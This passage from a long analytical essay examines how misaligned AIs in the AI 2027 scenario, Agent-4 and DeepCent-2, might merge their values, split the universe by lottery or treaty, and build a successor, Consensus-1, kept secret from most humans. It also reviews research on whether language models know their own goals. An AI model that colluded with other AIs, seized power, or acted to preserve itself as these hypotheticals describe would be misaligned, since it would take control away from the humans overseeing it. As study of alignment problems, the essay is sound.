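| Steeply (square of the share) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The lottery is twice as good as the war in every row. The share can be much better than the lottery, but in the last row it is worse than the war. If DeepCent-2 does not know which row it is in, the lottery is the safer choice.

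But it does have to know how it feels about losing. The table assigns the same value to a universe run by Agent-5 as to one in which both AIs are gone. If DeepCent-2 would hate what Agent-5 did with the universe, the lottery is less attractive, because it raises Agent-5's chance of winning from 40% to 80%. If an Agent-5 victory would be more than a quarter as bad for DeepCent-2 as its own victory would be good, the lottery is worse for it than war. The same goes for an AI that would count its own deletion as a loss in itself.

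The practical difficulty is that the loser of the draw has every reason to back out. Two AIs that don't trust each other can still make the draw fair. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a sealed copy, then they open both and use the total to decide the winner. But Gatlen asks how either AI could be sure of the other's deletion without gaining the power to eliminate it before the draw, and there is no stronger third party to enforce the result. He thinks problems like these might make any form of cooperation prohibitively difficult.

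### A successor that enforces a treaty

The AIs could build the missing third party themselves. AI 2027 briefly mentions two designs for a successor that superintelligences could build together. One carries out a compromise between both sides' interests, and the other always obeys a treaty they have agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a document like the Spec can also align it to a treaty.

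They also explain how two sides that don't trust each other could reach the point where most of their chips enforce the treaty, as in the slowdown ending. Each side replaces its old chips a few at a time while the other monitors the replacement. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other side has. Once most of the new chips are in place, a cheating side's own infrastructure will also search for any datacenters that side has hidden.

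A treaty can refer to things both sides can observe, such as chips, territory and weapons, so nobody has to extract a party's drives from its network. This avoids only half of Gatlen's objection, which is about transplanting values as well as extracting them. The AIs can at least write down a treaty about borders, but they still have to make the successor care about it, which could be as hard as making it care about anything else.

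Veld's AIs begin by cooperating without combining their values. When Agent-4 first reaches China, it and the Chinese AI form what Veld likens to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together throughout DeepCent. Each would like to cooperate while that is useful and then betray the other, but neither can seize power alone, so the alliance holds. An AI can join such an alliance knowing almost nothing about its own values, as long as it sees that it would do worse alone. The alliance fails once that stops being true.

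By December 2027 they can no longer rely on this, because Elara-3 may soon become powerful enough to dispose of the other two. The three design Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI arms control and to uphold their division of space, which they keep secret from all but the highest levels of the American government. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, the treaty's signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the cables that would let the rest train new models, and accept mass surveillance.

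In Veld's version, the parents survive, unlike Agent-5 in the race ending, and Consensus-1 works more like a government. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for their own parts of space and pursue their goals themselves, so neither has to tell anyone what those goals are, and Agent-4 can remain confused about its own.

But they still have to trust the enforcer. At the end of 2028 they are fairly, but not entirely, certain that they have built the division of space into its goals. It works, but Veld notes that it could have failed. He tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty protecting many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether this reflects something real or only a lack of imagination.

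A treaty also protects only what the AIs thought to include. To draft one, an AI needs to know its worst fears and what it cannot give up. That is less than a full ranking of its drives, but more than Agent-4 knew when it put the question off. If Agent-4 later finds that it can't stand something Deep-2 is doing, and the treaty doesn't cover it, Consensus-1 will protect Deep-2's right to continue.

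## Whether a messy agent has one right set of values to find

If we say that Agent-4 might later find that it can't stand something, we assume that there is already a fact about its values to find. Most plans for a merger depend on the same assumption. A weighted sum needs each parent's utilities, research into an AI's circuits is supposed to uncover them, and a saved snapshot is supposed to preserve them until somebody has time to look. But Agent-4's drives might be able to settle into several different sets of values, with nothing about Agent-4 making one of them the right one. If so, no amount of research could identify the right set.

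### The advice of a better-informed self

Philosophers have asked the same thing about people. If a person's good depends on what they want, mistaken beliefs are a problem. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, though drinking it would not be good for them. Perhaps their good depends instead on what they would want if they knew all the facts. A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote shows why this isn't quite right either. Someone who wants to see a film ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and so would not want to look it up.

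The usual fix is to ask the informed version of the agent for advice. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) discusses the best-known proposal, which Peter Railton made in 1986. On Railton's view, a person's good is whatever he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Accounts like this are called ideal-adviser theories. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition resembles them, but crazy88 notes that it is meant as a way for an AI to learn what people value well enough to act on it, and does not have to define value.

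An ideal adviser would clear up some of Agent-4's confusion. If one of its drives rests on a false belief about what graders reward, the adviser would correct that belief. The harder cases arise when Agent-4 has all its facts right and still wants conflicting things.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. On his view, some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to live another with an open mind. The adviser might try the lives one after another, with amnesia after each, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and the adviser who remembers them has its own point of view. That view will also change over time, so there will be many advisers, some of whom disagree. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad, or that the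 adviser might compare its limited original with its own perfect state and conclude that the original would be better off dead.

The philosopher Connie Rosati made two related objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. The first is that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality left with which to prefer one of them. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of complete insensitivity, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, changes the chooser's tastes, because each life requires a different sort of person. The second is that even if such an adviser existed, a person might not care what it wanted. Someone who hates chocolate, for example, has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

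An AI can avoid part of this. Agent-4 doesn't need amnesia, because it can start a fresh copy from the same file for each life and let the copies report back. But somebody still has to compare the reports. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, in which versions of the agent that have developed along different paths vote and trade with one another. They admit that its members need to be chosen carefully, because if most of the possible lives would drive the agent insane, most members chosen at random would be insane.

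Some of the objections may also set too high a standard. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate that gwern wrote for LessWrong, points out that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake. No system for judging lives could meet that standard, so failing to meet it is not a flaw specific to this one. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. This sounds sensible for humans, but it helps less with an AI that keeps redesigning itself, because what the AI can know changes with every version.

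Shemmer raises a problem that giving the adviser more information would not solve. Suppose the adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for the original. That wouldn't make hard work good for the original, because the adviser may simply be nasty. Railton's view relies on the adviser being well disposed towards the original, but that means wanting what is good for the original, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. In AI 2027, Agent-4's most obvious adviser is Agent-5, its direct descendant, which is far better informed. Agent-5 gives Agent-4 reliable advice only because Agent-4 built it to be on Agent-4's side.

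### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose agent A, from the earlier examples, begins by giving research and approval a weight of 0.5 each. It spends a century doing research and a century among admirers to find out what each life is like. Doing something for a long time makes A care about it more, as often happens with people. Say each century closes half the gap between A's current weight on that century's activity and 1.

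| What A does first | Research weight at the start | After the first century | After the second century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Both versions of A have now lived both lives and know the same facts, but they still disagree about what to do. As before, plan X scores 10 for research and 0 for approval, plan Y scores 0 for research and 10 for approval, and plan Z scores 6 for each. Choosing alone, the version that did research first picks Y, which it values at 6.25. The other version picks X, which it also values at 6.25. Neither picks Z, which was the favourite before the reflection began.

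Asking which order A would endorse on reflection doesn't settle which is right, because the version of A that prefers Y will say that its own history led to the right answer, and so will the version that prefers X. Each version's approval is weak evidence for the procedure that produced it, since successful brainwashing would also win its subject's approval. A could average the two results and go back to equal weights, but averaging is another procedure, and A would need a reason to trust it over the others.

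Better predictions often settle arguments about method in science, but Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why they don't settle arguments about goals. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, so reality "hits back". A utility function makes no predictions, and a reflecting mind could settle on any of several consistent ones. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, similarly expects the first advanced AIs to be a mess of interconnected kludges, whose eventual behaviour depends on the details of how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith says this description also fits humans.

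The order could matter less than in this example. If practice closed only a hundredth of the gap each time, both versions of A would end up near equal weights and both would choose Z. Nobody has measured how strongly reflection depends on its path in a mind like Agent-4. Carlsmith thinks that people who expect human values to converge after enough reflection are relying on a strong and convenient hypothesis that needs a defence. Expecting AIs' values to converge relies on a similar hypothesis, which also needs a defence.

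### What untangling can remove

An agent that makes its values consistent has to give something up, possibly something central to what it cared about. Agent-4 faces this danger when it tries to separate its real goals from its old strategies.

Say it has three drives, for research, for approval and for the welfare of people, and can find a plausible story about each. Approval mattered only as a sign that the research was good. Research mattered only because it helped people. And helping people mattered only because people then approved. Each story is a perfectly reasonable account of how a drive might have grown up in training. If Agent-4 acts on each story as soon as it comes to it, the result depends on where it starts:

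| First story Agent-4 considers | What it drops first | What it drops next | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval was only a sign of good research | Approval | Research | Welfare of people |
| Research was only a way to help people | Research | Welfare of people | Approval |
| Helping people was only a way to win approval | Welfare of people | Approval | Research |

Agent-4 could avoid this by considering all three stories before dropping any drive. It would then notice that the stories are circular, and might conclude that it values all three drives for their own sake. That seems wiser, but it leaves Agent-4 with as many drives as before and no weights for them. Agent-4 also needs a rule for when the evidence against a drive is strong enough to delete it, and different drives may favour different rules. A strong drive for simplicity, for example, would favour deleting early.

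This makes it risky to insist on consistent values as a condition of merging. If DeepCent-2 refused to sign until Agent-4 had produced a consistent list of its values, Agent-4 might drop whichever values were hardest to reconcile with the rest, and a later version of it might regard that as mutilation.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

DeepCent-2 might try to skip Agent-4's reflections and infer Agent-4's values from its behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this cannot work without further assumptions if the agent may be irrational.

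They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives its action in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function, R, and a planner, p, neither of which anyone can observe directly. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A proposed planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, which means that together they produce exactly that behaviour.

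Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a model of how an agent makes decisions) would turn that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same policy regardless. Someone who eats breakfast every day could therefore want breakfast, hate it, or want only to count the stars, depending on which planner we assume they have.

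Some of these explanations are remarkably simple. Take an agent that does research in the laboratory and seeks approval in front of graders:

| Reading of the agent | Score for what it does | Score for the alternative | How it chooses | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Research in the laboratory, approval in front of graders |
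| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | The same |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule | The same |

A successor built on the first reading would give the agent laboratories and graders. One built on the second would take them away to help it, and one built on the third could leave the agent out of the agreement. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. This is a worse problem than the missing unit of utility, which leaves the agent's order of preference intact. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

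Scientists often face this problem, because many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't identify the right explanation here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits yields the policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three readings in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

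Whatever the true explanation of an agent's behaviour is, an observer can reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back. The result predicts the same behaviour with an only slightly longer program, so an observer can't distinguish what the agent wants from the exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human would be longer than the crude ones, because it would have to say which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get all such details right.

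The result is hard to avoid. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the true explanation took a single character, but one would need to know the explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can express basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. Taking running time into account doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three readings above but allow mixtures of them.

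People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what is reasonable, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. DeepCent-2 and Agent-4 both learned from human writing and might have picked up many of the same assumptions, so DeepCent-2 might interpret Agent-4's behavior much as a person would. It could still misjudge drives that no human has.

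### Whether looking inside helps

The theorem is about behaviour, but an AI can examine more than its behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

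Her call doesn't reveal whether she is after the money or Bob, but her algorithm could. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below a half, she is after Bob. This assumes that the part of the algorithm labelled "chance of winning" does represent her chance of winning.

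Agent-4 could check such labels by changing an internal signal and observing the effect, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with a coding model's current task. This would probably rule out the more far-fetched readings. A network that predicts the results of its actions and then picks those it scores highly doesn't look like an anti-rational agent, even if the theorem allows that reading.

But Alice has one goal and a tidy algorithm. Suppose Agent-4 finds a circuit that makes it exaggerate its results whenever a grader is present. One could call the circuit a desire for approval, which a successor ought to satisfy, or a bias, which a successor ought to correct because it distorts Agent-4's love of research. Both descriptions fit the same wiring. Agent-4 might well find another circuit that makes it disapprove of the first, but it would then have to decide which of the two represents its values.

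The agent also can't simply rely on its own opinion of what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument for the other side. An AI's judgements might be more stable, but it would still have to choose which parts of itself to treat as its values.

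### When the concepts go out of date

The drives discussed so far have at least had clear objects, such as research and approval, but an agent can lose those too as it comes to understand the world better. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an agent's model of what the world contains its ontology, and describes the crisis that follows when an agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology and then replaces that ontology with another.

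His first example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now understands the world better but no longer knows what its goal means.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. The agent chooses two mappings, one from states in the new model to states in the old one and another back, that make the models' predictions match as closely as possible. These predictions cover what each action will do and what the agent will then see. The agent then gives each new state the utility of the old state, or mixture of old states, that it maps to.

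He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still knew where to stand. The new middle position had no counterpart, and the method treated it as roughly half the old second position and half the old third.

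That did no harm, because the agent only wanted to reach the end. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have been worth 1 to it and the middle one about 0.5. The agent's original goal doesn't determine whether the middle position should be worth half or nothing. De Blanc says that the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models, and he mainly hoped to interest other people in the problem.

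Agent-4 would face many such middle positions. It learned to want approval from graders, and after 2030 there are hardly any humans left to grade it. It would have to decide whether approval counts when it comes from a bioengineered creature designed to approve of everything. AI 2027 evidently assumes that it does, but Agent-4 could have decided that it counts for half, or for nothing. Agent-5's goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 has the same problem, since it is unclear what still counts as Agent-4 after the rewrite.

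An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc dislikes this design for AIs that humans build, because such an agent may tamper with the signal instead of improving the world. Two merging AIs would have a similar reason to dislike it, since a successor could satisfy both by feeding them pleasant signals.

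### How much small differences matter

Perhaps all the ways of reflecting and translating would lead Agent-4 to nearly the same values, and the successor could use any of them. But Carlsmith discusses an argument that nearly the same may not be good enough. Two sets of values can agree closely over the situations in which an agent learned them, but a superintelligence searches a vastly larger range of possible worlds for the best one. The two sets may no longer agree over that range, so the best world by one may be no better than a random world by the other.

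He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city but end up on opposite sides of the map. Religious and utilitarian morality both favour giving to charity. Taken to extremes, religious morality might have everybody singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes, and utilitarian morality might fill the universe with rats on heroin.

Carlsmith follows the argument mainly to see where it leads. If small differences in values are fatal, most humans would ruin the future by each other's standards, and a person might even ruin it by the standards they held before reading a certain book. He thinks the argument is far from airtight and that many people would do much better than it implies.

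Two versions of an agent can prefer very different universes even though each would lose little if the other got its way. Suppose one version of Agent-4 gives research a weight of 0.51 and approval 0.49, a second version has the weights reversed, and any resource can produce equal amounts of either. The first would fill the universe with laboratories and the second with admirers. Each version values its own universe at 0.51 and the other's at 0.49, so it would lose only about 4% by getting the other's universe.

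A difference in what a drive is about can do far more damage than a difference in its weight. Suppose one version of a drive is for approval from a mind that understands the work, and another is for any sign of approval. In training, graders supplied both at once, so the two versions produced identical behavior. A powerful successor that served the second version would make as many signs of approval as it could, in whatever form took the fewest resources, perhaps a tiny machine with a green light. By the first version's standard, these would be worthless. A merger could therefore probably survive rough weights, but it would be in trouble if the concepts were wrong, and the concepts are what a change of ontology unsettles.

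### Choosing among several answers

A messy agent need not give up on merging its values even if no single set is right. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares the problem to defining baldness. Some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and a good definition should allow for that. If some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. Other cases are still clear, because there are many lives that every informed self would reject.

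On this view A can accept any of several results, and its partner can help it to choose. Alone, the two versions of A picked Y and X. But if either merges with agent B, which values X, Y and Z at 0, 4 and 5, their joint totals are as follows:

| Version of A | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first (weight 0.375) | 3.75 | 10.25 | 11 |
| Approval first (weight 0.625) | 6.25 | 7.75 | 11 |

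Both versions of A would agree with B on Z, so the order of A's reflection doesn't affect the merger, though it decided the outcome when A was alone. This won't always happen. If B had liked Y as much as Z, the first version would have chosen Y. But compromise often favours middling plans, and the possible versions of A are more likely to agree on those.

Indecision can even make bargaining easier. If A has no preference between Y and Z, it can let B choose and ask for something in return. But a series of such deals can leave A worse off. Suppose A holds Z, which scores 6 and 6, and, as in the earlier case, accepts any weight on research from 0.2 to 0.8. It can't rank Z against Y, so it agrees to swap. It can't rank Y against a plan that scores 5 and 5, so it agrees again. A has now exchanged Z for a plan that is worse on any weighting. It can protect itself by judging the deals as a whole,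 or by refusing any plan that is clearly worse than one it has already given up.

The reply is weakest when A's possible selves find each other's results appalling. If one informed version of Agent-4 cherishes humans and another would clear them away to make room for laboratories, each would regard the other's result as a catastrophe. Agent-4 could reserve part of its share of the universe for each version, or let a parliament of them decide. It would then have to choose which versions to include, and DeepCent-2 would also have an interest in that choice because the parliament's members would become its partners.

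## What experiments show about AI models' knowledge of their own goals

Whichever versions of itself Agent-4 included, it would have to start from its current drives, and somebody would have to know what those are. The easiest way to find out is to ask it. Researchers have been asking today's models about their preferences and habits and checking the answers against what the models do. An AI might know its drives and lie about them, but even an honest answer won't help a merger much if the AI doesn't know what its drives are.

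### Looking inward or looking back

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that outsiders don't share. People usually know they are hungry without observing their own behavior, while anyone else has to infer it from what they do. A model that infers its goals from its own answers is only observing itself, and an outsider with the same answers could do as well. For example, after writing a sentence, one model correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A different model could infer the setting just as accurately from the same sentence.

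Introspection here means that a system reports on its internal states without inferring them from its own behaviour or repeating what it was taught about itself. An AI that can only observe its own behaviour has little advantage over its negotiating partner in working out its own values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that very different sets of values can fit the same behaviour, which is a problem for such an AI as well as for any outside observer.

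Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) began the current line of experiments with *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and the models did this better than other models trained to predict those answers from the same data. But a model could do this by first computing its answer internally, which would reveal what it was going to answer but not why.

### Planting a preference and asking about it

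To test whether a model knows why it makes its choices, researchers need to know the reason themselves, so they usually train a preference into the model. They fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of choices that all follow some pattern, without ever describing the pattern. Then they ask the model about the preference in a new conversation.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could report their new tendencies with significant accuracy, without any clues in the conversation. They could not have been repeating a description from their training examples, because the examples contained only choices.

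Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made the test quantitative in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 agents, each of which chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agents always chose the option with the higher weighted score. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, using training data that didn't include the weights.

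They then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated statistically how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

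| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and the original model's guesses, before any planting | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The training also helped with preferences nobody had planted. When the models chose for 100 new characters based on their own ideas of what those characters would like, the correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for humans is about 0.80.

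With a correlation of 0.54, a model would get the sign of a weight wrong about a third of the time if the reported and actual weights both followed bell curves. For example, it might report wanting high ceilings while choosing low ones. At 0.75, it would still get the sign wrong nearly a quarter of the time. A rough estimate of a weight is often good enough for two merging AIs, but a successor that had the sign wrong would work against the drive it was supposed to serve.

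### Does the report come from the preference?

Plunkett and colleagues are careful not to call this introspection. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might have given it the preference and, separately, a disposition to describe that preference correctly. As *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes, a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Such a report could become wrong as soon as the drive changed, which is a problem for an AI that keeps retraining itself.

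There is some evidence that models' self-descriptions keep up with changes in their behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The models described themselves as more harmful than before, and this description shifted back after further training realigned them. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code. "More harmful" is also a very coarse description, and it doesn't show how the models arrived at it.

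Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the route directly in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They repeated the experiment with the invented characters on Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the planted preferences. The reports of two of the smaller models ended up negatively correlated with their own choices.

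Even the largest model learned to act on its preferences much earlier than it learned to report them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The gap was much smaller when the model could reason before answering.

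Atkinson and colleagues think the delay is related to where the model stores the preference. A language model processes text through a series of layers. When they removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the preference had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. Perhaps the part of the model that verbalizes preferences can use only information available in early enough layers. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which couldn't report its preferences after ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

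In 32 models that reported their preferences well, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing and those that mattered for reporting had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 means identical. In 32 matched models that chose well but reported badly, the average was 0.08. This is good evidence that the accurate reports draw on the preference, at least for preferences this simple.

A test like this would appeal to DeepCent-2 because it doesn't require understanding the report. But it does require access to the other AI's network. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so Atkinson and colleagues can tell groups of models apart but can't judge a single model, and DeepCent-2 would have only one Agent-4 to judge.

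### Inserting a thought

Researchers can also know the right answer by putting something into the model's internal state and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with the company's Claude models. For each of 50 words, he asked the model to talk about the word and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented that word. Then he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

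He counted a success only if the model noticed the injection, identified the concept correctly, and did so before the word had appeared in its answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some variants trained not to refuse requests gave many, and models trained only to predict text succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

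In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 out of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. Agent-4 would be in that position, because nobody could tell it in advance which drives to look for.

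In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier internal state to decide what it intended, which is a form of self-knowledge. It also means that anyone who could edit Agent-4's activations might get it to accept an inserted goal as its own.

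Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection results show a model monitoring its own states. In Lindsey's design, a model that merely noticed something odd would give the same answers as one that noticed an injected thought. So they added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model, in an ordinary instruction, that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they also reported injections in the new trials. When asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

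Singh and colleagues couldn't run this control on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. Oddness alone also doesn't explain how Claude named the right concept, though the injected pattern would itself have pushed Claude towards the word. The control still matters to a merger, because an AI that can't tell a preoccupation in its network from one its instructions have just given it could mistake a passing concern from the negotiation for one of its drives.

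They also re-examined an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so the models hadn't needed privileged access to their own activations to succeed.

### Habits that nobody planted

Experiments with planted preferences are clean, but Agent-4's drives arose by accident during training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about behaviour the models already had. They used nine existing tests, including tests of lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. For each test, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under various conditions, and asked it to predict those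 rates.

They compared its predictions with several that didn't depend on self-knowledge:

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
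| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour were no less accurate when the question did not mention the model. A model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Larger, newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the result is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. The predictions improved when Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own past behaviour, but another model given the same records predicted better still. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour.

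Some of this may be reluctance rather than ignorance, since several models denied that they would ever do certain harmful things. Reluctance could explain the 0.04 figure, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the model did no better than a general description of AI assistants when it was shown the exact questions.

These results seem to conflict with the correlations of 0.5 to 0.75 that Plunkett and colleagues found, but Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile them. While a model is making a choice, the network has to represent whatever drives that choice, so training can connect that representation to a report. A single run doesn't represent how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to imagine one particular choice, and Macbeth's taste in condos may be compact enough for the network to look up. A drive that appears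 only as a pattern over many different situations would be much harder to report.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects of fine-tuning, which are even closer to Agent-4's drives. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests than the model it started from. Then they asked the models how they had changed.

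When asked directly, the models did worse than random guessing. Yoshida and colleagues then trained an add-on to help them report such changes, and tested it on new models and on kinds of harm that it had not seen in training. In the Qwen part of this test, the possible answers were "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged". Models without the add-on were right 22% of the time, and models with it were right 56% of the time. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48%. On some of the other tests, a simple classifier reading the network's activations did at least as well as the add-on, so the activations contained the information, but the models had no special skill at retrieving it.

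Real behaviour can also have causes that nobody would think to ask about. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the parameters were named "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. If some of Agent-4's apparent drives depend on details like this, it could be quite wrong about what it wants and have no reason to suspect it.

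### Training models to explain themselves

Most models are not trained to explain their own workings, so they may do it poorly only because they lack practice. According to Lindsey, models can misdescribe even how they do calculations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to identify what activated patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, and trained several models to describe those patterns. Llama-3.1-8B described its own patterns better than a model nearly nine times its size did. On a kind of pattern not included in the training, it scored about 50 out of 100, while the larger model scored 34 at best.

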